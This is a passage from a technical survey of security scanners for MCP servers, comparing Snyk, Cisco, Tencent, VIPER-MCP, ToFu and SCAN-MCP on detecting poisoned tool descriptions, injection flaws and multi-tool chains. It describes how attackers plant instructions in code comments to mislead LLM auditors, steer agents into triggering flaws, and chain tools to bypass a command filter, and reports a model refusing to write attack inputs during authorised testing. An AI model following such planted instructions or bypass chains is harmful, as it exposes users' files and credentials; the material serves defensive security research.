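A developer can exploit this by writing an innocuous description for a malicious tool. Checking the description for hidden instructions or fingerprinting it would not detect a change made only in the code, like the one in postmark-mcp. Zhao and colleagues' 120 malicious servers also carried attacks in their code, and mcp-scan detected only four of the servers.

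### Starting a server in order to inspect it

To get a local server's tool list, the scanner has to start the server, which runs its start-up code. If that code is malicious, the scanner sets off the attack just as a host would. The scan adds little risk if the user already runs the server every day. The risk is greater when the user wants to check an unfamiliar configuration file, perhaps from a downloaded project, before trusting it.

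Santilli showed in *Execute First, Ask Never* (April 2026) that version 0.4.3 of the scanner ran the commands in the file without displaying them or asking for permission, and hid the servers' output by default. In Santilli's test, the command sent information about the machine to another program and then quit. The scanner reported only that it could not start the server.

Santilli, a former Snyk employee, had reported the problem on 28 February. Snyk closed the report on 15 April as an accepted risk and paid a $100 bounty, arguing that its main command-line tool also runs code from the projects it examines. Santilli replied that the main tool runs code to work out a project's dependencies, whereas people use Agent Scan to decide whether a configuration is safe to run. That seems right, and Snyk reopened the report the next day. It promised to ask before running anything, to show the servers'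 output and to explain the risk in its documentation.

Snyk's version 0.5.0 includes this prompt. It shows the command for each local server, with any secrets in the environment variables blacked out, and the user approves or declines each one. Version 0.6 also prompts the user before contacting remote servers. For unfamiliar configurations, Snyk recommends running the whole scan in a sandbox, a disposable, isolated environment such as a virtual machine, but the user must set one up.

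A confirmation prompt helps most when the command looks suspicious. Many launch commands only name a package to download and run, and the user can't tell from the name what the package will do. Once the user agrees, the server runs with the user's privileges unless the scan is sandboxed. Automated scans can't wait for an answer, so they skip local servers unless the operator sets `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`, which starts them all without asking.

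Santilli would prefer a scanner that reads the commands in a configuration file without starting any servers, unless the user explicitly asks for a deeper check. Snyk's commercial service never starts the servers. According to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the service matches each local server against a catalogue of servers that Snyk has already assessed. A server missing from the catalogue appears in the customer's inventory without a risk assessment, and servers that a company has written for its own use are the least likely to be in the catalogue.

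## Cisco MCP Scanner and Tencent AI-Infra-Guard: rules and language models as inspectors

A company that writes its own MCP servers has their source code, so it can check whether each tool's code matches its description. Two free programs use language models for this. MCP Scanner is from the networking company Cisco, and AI-Infra-Guard is from Zhuque Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Both are under the Apache 2.0 licence.

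### Cisco's checks on a server's text

Cisco's *MCP Scanner* can connect to a remote server, start a local one, or work through the configuration files of hosts such as Cursor and Visual Studio Code, according to the README for version 4.6.0. Starting a local server runs its code, as with Agent Scan. MCP Scanner collects the text of tools, prompts and resources, and any general instructions the server gives the model. Version 4.6.0 takes these instructions from the opening handshake, which the current version of MCP no longer has, so scanning newer servers may require a newer release.

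Several engines can then examine the text. One uses YARA, a pattern-matching language that malware researchers use to recognise harmful files. A YARA rule lists pieces of text and specifies which of them must appear. A rule for poisoned descriptions might require both the name of a credential file and a phrase about keeping something from the user, because either alone could be harmless. YARA runs on the user's machine, and users can add their own rules. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents*, a copy of a post about Cisco's scanners on Amazon's cloud, lists command injection and hard-coded credentials among the known threats this engine looks for. Cisco's own rules are public, so attackers can more easily evade them by rewording their text.

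The second engine is an LLM judge. Cisco lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tested models. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, but the scanner accepts many others, including models that run on the user's own computer. With a local model, the user pays no fee and doesn't have to send descriptions to another company.

The third engine sends the text to Cisco AI Defense, the company's commercial security service. It is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see how it reaches a verdict.

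In Cisco's sample report, all three engines rate the tool `execute_system_command` high severity. YARA reports system access and command injection, the LLM judge reports prompt injection and tool poisoning, and Cisco's service reports only "security violation". A team that sorts findings by type would therefore file this tool under different headings depending on the engine. The engines all examined the same text, so their agreement on severity is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

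The three remaining checks are smaller and include a readiness check and a malware lookup. The readiness check applies 20 rules about reliability, such as whether a tool has a time limit and handles errors. The lookup compares the hashes of files in the server's package with those in VirusTotal, a database of known malware.

The prompt-defence check, which runs by default, searches descriptions for wording that protects against 12 kinds of attack and warns if it is missing. A one-sentence description of a harmless weather tool would probably lack most of this wording, so these warnings are weak evidence of danger. Adding the wording could also trigger warnings from older versions of Agent Scan, which flag descriptions that instruct the model.

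### Comparing the code with the description

None of these engines would detect a mismatch between a tool's harmless description and its harmful code, so Cisco added a behavioural mode to do this. Cisco gives the example of a tool that claims to validate email addresses but sends the user's whole address book to an outside server. A conventional code analyser could find the network call but couldn't tell whether it was part of the tool's job.

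The behavioural mode supports ten programming languages, including Python, JavaScript and Go, and works in four steps:

1. It breaks the source code down into functions and other components.
2. It treats every tool parameter as untrusted and follows its value through the code, to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation such as a network call.
3. It maps which functions call which others, including functions in other files. This matters because a tool may look clean and leave the harmful work to a helper function.
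4. It gives the resulting evidence to a language model, which compares it with the tool's documentation and reports anything undisclosed.

Cisco argues for combining the two methods because each covers a weakness of the other. Fixed rules can trace data precisely but can't judge its purpose. Language models can, but they may miss a path through the code or report one that doesn't exist.

Besides hidden network calls and data theft, the mode reports unsafe handling of input and tools that are described as safe but lack the protections. Cisco says it would have caught a tool that, like postmark-mcp, secretly copied emails to an outsider. This is plausible because an email tool's description would not account for the extra recipient, but Cisco doesn't report running the scanner on that package.

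The method has less to compare when a description is vague, such as "Manages your cloud account", which could cover almost anything the code does. It also can't check a remote server whose code the user doesn't have. Cisco recommends the text-based engines in that case.

### What runs without a key, and when to run it

| Cisco check | What it inspects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| YARA rules | Text from the server | Nothing further |
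| Prompt-defence check | Tool descriptions | Nothing further |
| Readiness check | Tool definitions | Nothing further |
| LLM judge | Text from the server | A model, which may run locally |
| Behavioural mode | Source code | A model, which may run locally |
| VirusTotal lookup | Files in the package | A VirusTotal key, free for limited use |
| Cisco AI Defense | Text from the server | A key for Cisco's commercial service |

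Cisco intends the scanner for use before a company connects a server to its AI systems. A development team can build it into the automatic checks that run whenever the code changes. For these checks, Cisco's documentation, *MCP Scanner*, describes an offline mode that reads a server's tool list from a saved file. With YARA alone, this mode needs no keys, internet connection or running server. Someone still has to produce the file, and it must match the list the server will send to real users.

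The behavioural mode takes longer and needs a model, so it fits better just before a release. The team can set the severity at which a finding stops the release. HKU SPACE's copy of the Amazon post describes a further checkpoint, a company registry that scans each server when someone registers it and disables it if the scan finds problems. New versions need to be scanned too, because postmark-mcp would have passed such a check 15 times before it turned malicious.

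### Tencent's auditor for source code

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that reads a server's code much as a human reviewer would (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, *Securing the AI Agent*, 2026). The user supplies the address of a code repository or uploads the files. The agent first works out what the project does, then looks for flaws. In the third and final stage, it re-examines each suspected flaw, removes false positives and writes the report.

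Within each stage, the model works in a loop. It requests a file or a search for a term, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model selects its next request. This lets it follow a suspicious value from one file to another. The loop ends when the model marks the stage as finished or reaches a fixed number of steps. On a large project, the program makes room by replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary, which could omit a detail that matters later.

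The rules are written instructions to the model. Each one defines a type of flaw, describes code that suggests it and lists when the model should not report it. Yang and colleagues devote much of each rule to these exclusions because they found that LLM auditors mainly err by reporting too much. Under every rule, the model should report only flaws that an attacker can trigger over the network. If a server builds a system command from the options its owner types when starting it, for example, the model should ignore this or give it a lower rating.

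The June 2026 report lists ten patterns:

| Pattern | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Hard-coded credentials and faulty login checks |
| Command injection | Network input that reaches a function that runs commands |
| Credential theft | Access to secrets, together with a way to send them out |
| Hard-coded secrets | Real keys that outsiders could obtain over the network |
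| Indirect prompt injection | Outside data placed in a prompt without separation |
| Tool-name confusion | Imitation of a well-known tool's name |
| Rug pull | Malicious shutdown of a service or withdrawal of a capability |
| Tool poisoning | Tampered results, or code that misbehaves only under certain conditions |
| Tool shadowing | Redefinition of another tool, or hidden instructions in descriptions |
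| Skill consistency | Backdoors, data theft and similar behaviour in packages that include an agent skill |

Some of these names are misleading to anyone who knows the usual terms. Hidden instructions in a description, which most researchers call tool poisoning, are classed here as tool shadowing. Tencent uses "rug pull" to mean that a service stops or loses a function, which is much narrower than the usual meaning of a trusted server becoming harmful. Anyone comparing reports from two scanners therefore needs to check how each one defines its labels.

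The table has no separate entries for path traversal or SSRF, but Tencent has since added rules. The README for Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard* lists 14 risk categories across MCP servers and skills. Tencent's July release notes, *AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* (2026), list several new MCP rules and a command-line version of the scanner that runs without the rest of the toolkit. Another release six days later added four more MCP rules, according to Cankurt's review of the toolkit, *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026).

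AI-Infra-Guard can also test a live server without its source code. In this mode the model receives only the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, and the results of calling them. It sends test inputs and evaluates the replies. If a test request tries to extract a database, a reply containing the database is evidence of a flaw, but the request itself is not, because the auditor wrote it. The tester needs the server owner's permission to make these calls.

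### Recognising exposed AI software

Many companies also run AI software that other machines can reach over a network. Examples are Ollama and vLLM, which run language models on a company's own hardware, and Dify, a platform for building agents. AI-Infra-Guard's infrastructure scan takes a network address, or a whole range of them, and looks for such programs and their known flaws:

1. The scanner requests a set of pages from each address. It compares their text, their technical headers and the site's icon with stored fingerprints. It can recognise Dify, for example, by the title of its web page or by its icon.
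2. If it recognises a program, it sends another request to find the version number.
3. It compares that number with rules that say which versions have which flaws.

The third step is hard because AI projects number their versions in many different ways. The program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as `b7824`, which the scanner turns into 7824. The scanner treats the first release candidate of version 1.0.0, which is a test version, as 1.0.0, and the label `latest` as higher than any number. These conversions can hide flaws. A rule of the form "lower than 0.8.0" will not flag a server that reports `latest`, even if the server has not been updated for a year. A rule for a flaw that the developers fixed in the final release will also miss the release candidate.

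If the scanner can't find a version number, it reports every known flaw for that program. This avoids missing a real problem but produces false alarms about up-to-date servers that don't reveal their version.

Yang and colleagues therefore sort findings by the strength of the evidence. A "verified" finding, the strongest kind, comes from a direct check. For example, the scanner requests agent configuration files that should not be public and reports them only if it receives a valid JSON file. This shows that the file is exposed, though not that it contains a secret. A "version-based" finding relies on the program's version number, and an "inferred" one only on the program's identity. In the June report, 87 of the 1,443 vulnerability rules (6%) named no version, so they could produce only inferred findings.

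The collection has grown quickly from the 75 programs it covered in that report. Cankurt reports 130 programs and 1,888 rules for version 4.5.0 in July. Tencent's notes for the 26 August release, *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026), report an increase to more than 2,000 known vulnerabilities.

The toolkit's web interface has no login, and Tencent warns users not to put it on a public network, where it would become an exposed AI service.

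### One weather server under both scanners

Suppose a developer downloads a weather server written in Python. Its only tool is described as "Returns the current weather for a location" and takes the location as its one parameter. The tool contacts a weather service and returns an accurate answer. But it also calls a helper function in another file, which reads the user's cloud login keys.

In one version of the server, the helper then sends the keys to an outside address. In the other, it copies them into a log on the same machine and sends nothing.

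| Check | Keys sent out | Keys copied to a log |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco: YARA, LLM judge and AI Defense | Should find nothing | Should find nothing |
| Cisco: behavioural mode | Should report it | Should report it |
| Tencent: source-code audit | Should report it | May leave it out |
| Tencent: test of the live server | Should find nothing | Should find nothing |
| Tencent: infrastructure scan | Should find nothing | Should find nothing |

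Cisco's three text engines receive a harmless name, description and schema. The prompt-defence check may produce warnings, but it would also do so for a legitimate weather tool. Tencent's live test fails because the tool returns an ordinary forecast. The infrastructure scan misses this server because it recognises only well-known programs.

Cisco's behavioural mode should notice both versions. The map of function calls leads to the helper, and the model should then recognise that a weather report doesn't require cloud login keys, regardless of where they go. Tracing the location parameter alone would not expose the problem, because it leads only to the weather service.

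Tencent's auditor would probably find the helper by searching the code for the names of credential files. The code fits the credential-theft pattern if it sends the keys off the machine, but not if it only logs them, because the pattern requires a way to send the secret out. Under the general restriction to network attacks, the auditor is also supposed to drop or downgrade the log-only finding. But a weather tool has no good reason to copy login keys, and a later update could send the log to the attacker.

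A different description could give Tencent's scanner the advantage instead. If the description were "Uses local settings to personalise the forecast", Cisco's model might classify login keys as "local settings" and not flag the tool. Tencent's credential-theft pattern doesn't depend on the description, so it would still match the version that sends the keys out.

### What an LLM judge adds and costs

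An LLM judge's main advantage is that it can consider a tool's purpose. Yang and colleagues note that reading a file of passwords and settings may be normal for a configuration manager but suspicious in an unrelated program. A pattern rule can match the line that opens the file in both programs, but it cannot tell the two cases apart unless someone writes an exception for every legitimate use.

Auditing servers with a language model takes time and money. AI-Infra-Guard's tasks take from milliseconds for simple matching to tens of minutes for work that uses a model. At ten minutes each, auditing 10,000 servers one after another would take about 69 days. Running many audits in parallel shortens the total time but doesn't reduce the cost. Tencent keeps costs down by using cheaper models for simple filtering and the strongest one for difficult judgements. However, if a cheaper model wrongly filters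 out a file, that file might never reach the strongest model.

The verdict also depends on the choice of model. Yang and colleagues ran their scanner for agent skills on nine models with the same instructions. It flagged 1.2% of harmless skills with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18.7% with GPT 5.5. GPT 5.5 also found slightly more of the harmful skills, 99.0% against 96.4%. The auditor for MCP servers may behave differently, but changing its model will probably change some verdicts too.

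Even two runs of the same model may disagree, because the model may read different files or weigh the same evidence differently. Developers will soon stop taking a release check seriously if the same code fails on Monday and passes on Tuesday. A team can reduce the problem by keeping the model version fixed and having a person review serious findings before they block a release. A clean result also needs caution, since another run might have found something.

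Finally, an LLM judge reads text that an attacker may have written. An attacker could add a comment to the weather server's code telling the auditor to ignore the helper function or declare the audit complete. A YARA rule can't be manipulated this way. Tencent strengthened its scanning agents against such injections in May 2026. Yang and colleagues describe two layers of defence. The first is an instruction to treat everything in the audited files as data, never as orders. In the second, the surrounding program prevents text from a file from adding tasks or ending the audit, and stops the file-reading tool from opening anything outside the project.

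The first layer works only if the model follows its instructions, and Shaikh and Montaruli saw a recent model identify an injection and then follow it anyway. The second layer is stronger, but a misleading comment can still affect the model's assessment. For example, a comment beside the helper might claim that the weather service requires cloud keys for billing, and a model that accepted this could drop the finding without violating its instructions. Cisco's behavioural mode is partly protected because a comment can't remove the file access that the code analysis has found, but a model still decides whether that access is acceptable.

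Besides giving a wrong verdict, a manipulated auditor could run harmful commands. Tencent's agent has a tool for running system commands, which it mostly uses to search code. Yang and colleagues describe a limit on which files the reading tool may open, but no similar limit on system commands. Auditing unfamiliar code is therefore safer in a sandbox that holds no passwords or keys except the one the model needs.

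## VIPER-MCP and SCAN-MCP: confirming flaws by running them

A scanner that only reads code may report many flaws that no attacker could use. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe an AI-powered search of more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories, in which only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable.

Two research programs combine code analysis with dynamic testing to weed out such false alarms. VIPER-MCP (May 2026) runs the tests automatically. SCAN-MCP (November 2026) prepares a test for each report, and a person carries it out. Both are designed on the assumption that the server's developer is honest, so they look for exploitable mistakes, not poisoned descriptions.

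### Following input to a dangerous operation

VIPER-MCP begins with taint analysis, a form of static analysis that marks untrusted input as "tainted" and follows it through the program. The analysis depends on three lists:

- sources, where untrusted input enters the program (in an MCP server, the tools' parameters)
- sinks, the operations that are dangerous if an attacker controls their input, such as running a system command
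- sanitisers, the checks or conversions that make the input safe.

The analysis raises an alert for every path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitiser.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool for Git, the program developers use to track changes to code. The tool takes a file path and inserts it between quotation marks in a system command. The path is the source, and the function that runs the command is the sink. A path that contains a quotation mark can end the quoted text early, which makes command injection possible. Nothing in the code prevents this, so the analysis raises an alert.

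The developer could fix the flaw by passing the path to Git as a separate argument, so that the system never interprets it as part of a command. The usual fix for path traversal is to work out the requested file's full location and check that it is inside the permitted folder. For SSRF, the usual fix is to allow requests only to a list of permitted addresses.

VIPER-MCP covers these three types of flaw in servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. These flaws are a sensible place to start. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) screened 119 public vulnerability records and found that 24 concerned MCP. Most of those 24 involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on the machine.

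The results depend heavily on the three lists. VIPER-MCP's list of sinks has 93 functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python, and the analysis will miss a flaw whose sink isn't on it. The analysis also raises a false alert when a developer's check is adequate but isn't on the list of sanitisers.

An alert points to a line in a file, but an agent can only call a tool. VIPER-MCP therefore runs a second analysis that finds the function containing the line and the tool that function belongs to. It also rechecks the path from source to sink.

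### Making an agent trigger the flaw

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can't call the server's tools directly. The attacker can only supply text for the agent to read, and the model then chooses a tool and fills in its parameters. VIPER-MCP connects a test agent to the server and searches for a request that sets off the flaw:

1. A language model writes four differently worded requests for each alert.
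2. The agent responds to each request. Extra code in the server records every call to a dangerous function, including the values it received.
3. A model gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent chose the right tool and one for how far the harmful value got.
4. If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewords the request. If it chose the right tool but the value didn't get through, VIPER-MCP changes the value. It then tries again, usually starting from one of the best attempts so far.

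Confirming the flaw in the Git tool took eight rounds. The agent first supplied an ordinary file path, and in later rounds it made the quotation marks harmless before sending the value. Models often clean up arguments in this way, which gives a badly written server some accidental protection. The server still needs its own check, because the attack succeeded in the eighth round.

A model also gives the final verdict, with access to a record of what the server did. The LLM judges in Cisco's and Tencent's scanners lack this record when they only read text or code. The verdict distinguishes a harmful value that reached the dangerous function from one that had a visible effect, such as the contents of a forbidden file appearing in the reply.

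VIPER-MCP's success depends heavily on which model writes and scores its requests. On 130 servers with known flaws, it triggered a flaw in 83 to 88 servers when GPT-5.4-mini filled those roles, depending on which model acted as the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, it triggered flaws in at most two, mainly because the model refused to write attacks.

### 106 new flaws in 39,884 repositories

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 MCP server repositories from GitHub. Counting only flaws with a visible effect, they found 106 that were previously unknown and reported them to the developers. By the time of the paper, 67 had received CVE identifiers, the standard public reference numbers for vulnerabilities.

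On a random sample of 500 servers, the whole process took an average of 15 minutes per server, including less than 90 seconds for the taint analysis.

The 106 flaws amount to about one per 376 repositories. This rate probably understates how common such flaws are, because a flaw counted only if the server started in the test environment and the agent could be steered into triggering it within a limited number of attempts.

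VIPER-MCP also doesn't look for SQL injection (input that changes a database query), code injection (input that the server runs as part of a program), logic errors, login bypasses or information leaks. Sun and colleagues exclude tools that are meant to run any command the user supplies, because that is their expected behaviour.

Padilla points out that VIPER-MCP did not test deployed servers, which may differ from the code on GitHub.

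### The comparison on 260 servers

Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with Cisco's MCP Scanner and with MCPSafetyScanner, an earlier program that Radosevich and Halloran (2025) introduced in *MCP Safety Audit*. MCPSafetyScanner uses three agents. A "hacker" agent retrieves the server's tools, resources and prompts and looks for ways to abuse them. An "auditor" agent searches the web, research papers and the forum Hacker News for similar vulnerabilities and their fixes. A "supervisor" agent combines the results into a report. The process takes less than a minute.

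One of Radosevich and Halloran's example reports describes how an attacker could use a file-writing tool to add their own login key to the user's machine, and recommends strict file permissions. The danger is real, but any tool that can write to any file poses it, even if its code contains no mistake.

The test set had 130 servers with known flaws of the kind that taint analysis looks for. It also had 130 servers that two security experts judged free of exploitable flaws of this kind. The false-negative rate is the share of vulnerable servers that a scanner missed, or 100% minus its recall.

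| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | False-negative rate | Harmless servers flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 7.7% | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 63.8% | 56 of 130 | 43.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 73.1% | 32 of 130 | 24.6% |

Cisco's scanner flagged 27% of the vulnerable servers and 25% of the harmless ones. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 36% of the vulnerable servers and 43% of the harmless ones. A warning from either scanner therefore gave almost no information about whether a server had one of these flaws.

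Both scanners assessed what the tools appeared able to do, but the flaws were in the tools' code. Sun and colleagues used Cisco's checks of descriptions and other metadata, which don't read source code. They also converted MCPSafetyScanner's written report into a yes-or-no verdict, which may have made the scanner look less useful than it would be to a developer who wants a list of risks to consider.

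The test favoured VIPER-MCP. Of the 130 vulnerable servers, 63 came from public vulnerability records, and the other 67 were included only because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it caught all 67 again, its ten misses were all among the 63 from public records, and its false-negative rate on those was 16%. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't model.

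The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because zero false alarms among 130 harmless servers is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

### ToFu: sending hostile input directly

In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) tested VIPER-MCP on other servers while evaluating their own program of the same name, which sends hostile values straight to the tools without going through an agent. A real attacker has to get those values past a model, but the researchers showed that this was possible in six agent frameworks. An attacker could have the model repeat a piece of text in the format of a tool call, and the framework then ran the call with the attacker's exact values.

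ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that runs software many times with automatically varied input. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that reads a forbidden file usually doesn't crash. ToFu therefore uses the tool's description to determine which inputs the tool should refuse. One tool, for example, was meant to take screenshots of webpages. When ToFu gave it the address of a file on the server's own disk, the tool returned a picture of the file and reported success. ToFu counted this as a violation because the tool's description covered only webpages.

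A language model selects checks for each tool from a set of 74 and writes the first test inputs. Fixed code, rather than the model, judges the results, either by recording which files and addresses the tool accesses or by checking whether the tool accepts an input it should refuse. The recording works only for Python servers.

On 273 open-source servers, ToFu reported 508 suspected bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and removed 152 duplicates. That left 253 verified bugs in 118 servers:

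| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---:|
| Reflected output | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

About 80% of the original reports described a real bug, but many of the bugs are fairly minor. Reflected output means a tool returns part of its input without making special characters harmless, which matters mainly if a browser or another program later interprets the text. Log injection lets an attacker add false entries to a log. These two types account for 173 of the 253 bugs (68%), and another 74 are of the three types VIPER-MCP covers.

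On the same 273 servers, VIPER-MCP's taint analysis flagged 48, and its agent confirmed a flaw in 11 of those. Four of the 11 were false alarms, because the tools exist to run code or commands from the user, and Sun and colleagues' own rules exclude such cases. Four false alarms in 273 servers is a low rate, but they make up more than a third of the confirmed flaws. Running a tool can prove that a command ran, but someone still has to decide whether the tool was supposed to allow it.

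The automatic test also missed real flaws. In one server, VIPER-MCP's taint analysis found an SSRF path that ToFu also reported, but the agent tried only a harmless public address, so it did not confirm the flaw.

Cisco's scanner, this time with its behavioural mode on, flagged 46 of the 273 servers. ToFu had found bugs in 23 of those (50%), compared with 43% of all the servers, so Cisco's warnings were again a poor guide to this kind of flaw. Ananto and colleagues say the scanner's YARA rules mostly matched words that describe powerful tools, such as those that run scripts or send email.

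ToFu's main limitation is that it needs a working server. Of the 1,404 repositories that offered tools, only 273 had a tool that ran successfully in the test environment. In one of those 273, 122 of the 123 tools failed because they needed a login. Results also vary between runs. Three runs each produced about 430 suspected bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three.

Anyone who repeats such tests needs a sandbox, because four servers affected the test machine during the study. One deleted files outside its own folder, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

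### Two tools that are dangerous together

ToFu tests one tool call at a time and VIPER-MCP traces input within a single tool, so neither is designed to find a flaw that depends on a sequence of tools. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) built SCAN-MCP, described in *Agent Smith in Action*, to find both these flaws and flaws in single tools.

Their main example is a server with two tools. `execute_command` runs system commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden word, such as `rm`, the command for deleting files. `write_file` saves text to a file. An attacker who can steer the agent gets around the restriction as follows:

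1. The agent calls `execute_command` with a command to delete some files. The tool finds the forbidden word and refuses.
2. The agent calls `write_file` to save the same command as a script. The tool accepts it, because its job is to save text.
3. The agent calls `execute_command` again, this time to run the script. The new command contains only the script's name, so it passes the check, and the script deletes the files.

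The check reads the command but not the file that the command runs. A conventional code analyser would probably miss the connection, because it follows calls from one function to another and neither tool's code calls the other. The two tools are linked only by the file and by the agent's decision to use them in that order. The earlier *ChainFuzzer* (Wu and Nan, 2026) tests complete agent applications for similar flaws, whereas SCAN-MCP analyses MCP servers.

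### How SCAN-MCP finds a chain

SCAN-MCP reads a server's source code and works towards a test that a person can carry out:

1. It finds the code behind each tool. A language model suggests the function that does the work, and the program checks the suggestion against the source code.
2. It extracts that function and the project's other functions that it calls, and leaves out the rest. This is called slicing. The slice for `execute_command` contains the check for forbidden words and the line that runs the command.
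3. A model lists the sources and sinks in each slice and cites the code for each one.
4. For every ordered pair of tools, a model answers whether the first could supply data to the second or make it possible to use. In the example, `write_file` can supply a script to `execute_command`. The answers form a graph in which the tools are points and the possible connections are arrows.
5. Fixed rules select paths through the graph. A path must begin with a tool that takes untrusted input, end with one that can do something dangerous, pass data at least once and involve no more than four tools.
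6. A model writes a sequence of calls to test the path and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file.
7. A researcher runs the sequence in an isolated virtual machine and looks for that effect.

A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so 10 tools give 90 pairs and 50 tools give 2,450. At the $0.0004 per pair that Zha and colleagues measured, checking all 2,450 would cost only about a dollar. Setting up each server for the final step takes far more effort, so they did this only for a sample.

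### 27,123 reports and 150 tests

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. They excluded 9,654 tools because the program couldn't find the code behind them. For the rest, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. The reports are unconfirmed, and each includes a proposed test that may not have been run.

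The researchers then tested all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers. They confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains, for a total of 124 (83%). Some of the other 26 may also be correct, because they counted a report as unconfirmed if its test needed an account or service they didn't have.

The sample differs too much from the full collection to support an estimate that the same share of all 27,123 reports, or about 22,400, describe real flaws. It had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and chains made up only 13% of its reports. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample. Zha and colleagues treat the larger figure as a sign of risk, not a count of vulnerabilities.

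There is stronger evidence that the 19 confirmed chains are in fact chains. For each one, the researchers reset the server and tried to produce the same effect with the last tool alone, using several kinds of input, and failed every time. The chains came from only nine servers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

One chain involved a widely used server that lets an agent control a web browser. The agent opened the attacker's page, clicked the button for choosing a file and uploaded a private file from the user's machine. Each action is normal browser use. The developers first replied that the problem was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later they fixed it by changing how the server handles upload paths.

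### The comparison on 100 servers

Zha and colleagues ran four other analysers on the same 100 servers and tested their reports in the same way. One was Semgrep, a general code analyser that uses fixed rules. Another was SCAN-MCP's main language model, applied directly to the source code without the mapping, slicing and filters.

| Analyser | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed | Precision |
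|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| Language model alone | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | No reports | 37% |
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | No reports | 19% |
| Cisco's behavioural mode | 0 of 2 | No reports | 0% |

SCAN-MCP had the highest precision and the most confirmed flaws, but it missed 43 of the 70 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. The two programs together found 148 single-tool flaws, so SCAN-MCP's recall for such flaws was at most 71% on this sample. A team with time to check the extra reports has good reason to run both.

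The figures for AI-Infra-Guard may also be out of date, because Zha and colleagues used version 2.6 and Tencent had released version 4.5.0 by July 2026. In their test, AI-Infra-Guard often treated harmless behaviour as a flaw, for example by reporting ordinary error messages as information leaks. Most of Semgrep's false alarms concerned dangerous functions that an attacker couldn't reach or could use only in a restricted way.

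SCAN-MCP misses some flaws because its filters discard them. Without the filters that require evidence in the code and match known dangerous operations, it produced 519 reports on the same servers. The researchers confirmed 168 of them, including all 124 from the original run and 44 new ones, but precision fell to 32%. Only about one in eight of the 369 additional reports was correct. Checking so many false reports would take an enormous amount of work in a survey of 10,000 servers, but finding extra flaws could justify the effort for a company examining one important server.

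Both reports from Cisco's behavioural mode were wrong. One was about a normal use of an access key, and the other was about code that didn't belong to any tool the server offered. The low number of reports is less surprising, because this mode looks for differences between a tool's description and what its code does. `execute_command` is described as running commands and does run them, so there is no difference to report, even though an attacker can get around its restriction. The comparison shows that the mode can't replace a search for programming mistakes, but it doesn't test how well the mode detects deliberately hidden behaviour, because the study assumed that all the servers were honest.

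SCAN-MCP looks for chains only within a single server, so it would miss the same attack if one server wrote the script and another ran it.

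## A census of the public MCP registry

The official MCP registry is a public directory where developers list servers under fixed names. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 to estimate how common weak servers are and how often servers change. The census used only public records and public code. Kraishan did not run the servers or contact any live ones.

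### From registry entries to findings

The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, because each new version of a server gets a record of its own. A record can contain a short description, the packages to install and the addresses of remote servers. The oldest dates from September 2025. The work then had four steps:

1. Kraishan fetched source code from GitHub for 14,353 servers, 66% of the registry, taking at most 40 files from each repository and leaving out tests and demos. Most of the other servers either listed no usable GitHub repository or listed one that no longer existed.
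2. A scanner compared 248,817 files with 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness. It reported 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers (15.2%).
3. Kraishan checked 414 items by hand. They comprised 294 findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing.
4. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's record with the next.

Servers without available code do not count as clean. They are left out of the percentages, so the results say little about closed-source servers.

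### Correcting for false alarms

Each pattern matches text of a particular form, with exceptions for comments, placeholder keys and other harmless matches. This works well when a single line is enough to identify the problem. For example, an unpinned dependency is visible in one entry of the package list, and 39 of the 42 findings of this kind were correct, a precision of 0.93.

The pattern covers only the line that runs a system command, but whether that line is dangerous depends on the rest of the program. Only 7 of the 42 command-injection findings were correct, a precision of 0.17. Kraishan recommends tracing the data through the code, as VIPER-MCP does, before asking a person to review such findings.

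| Class | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unauthenticated exposure | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
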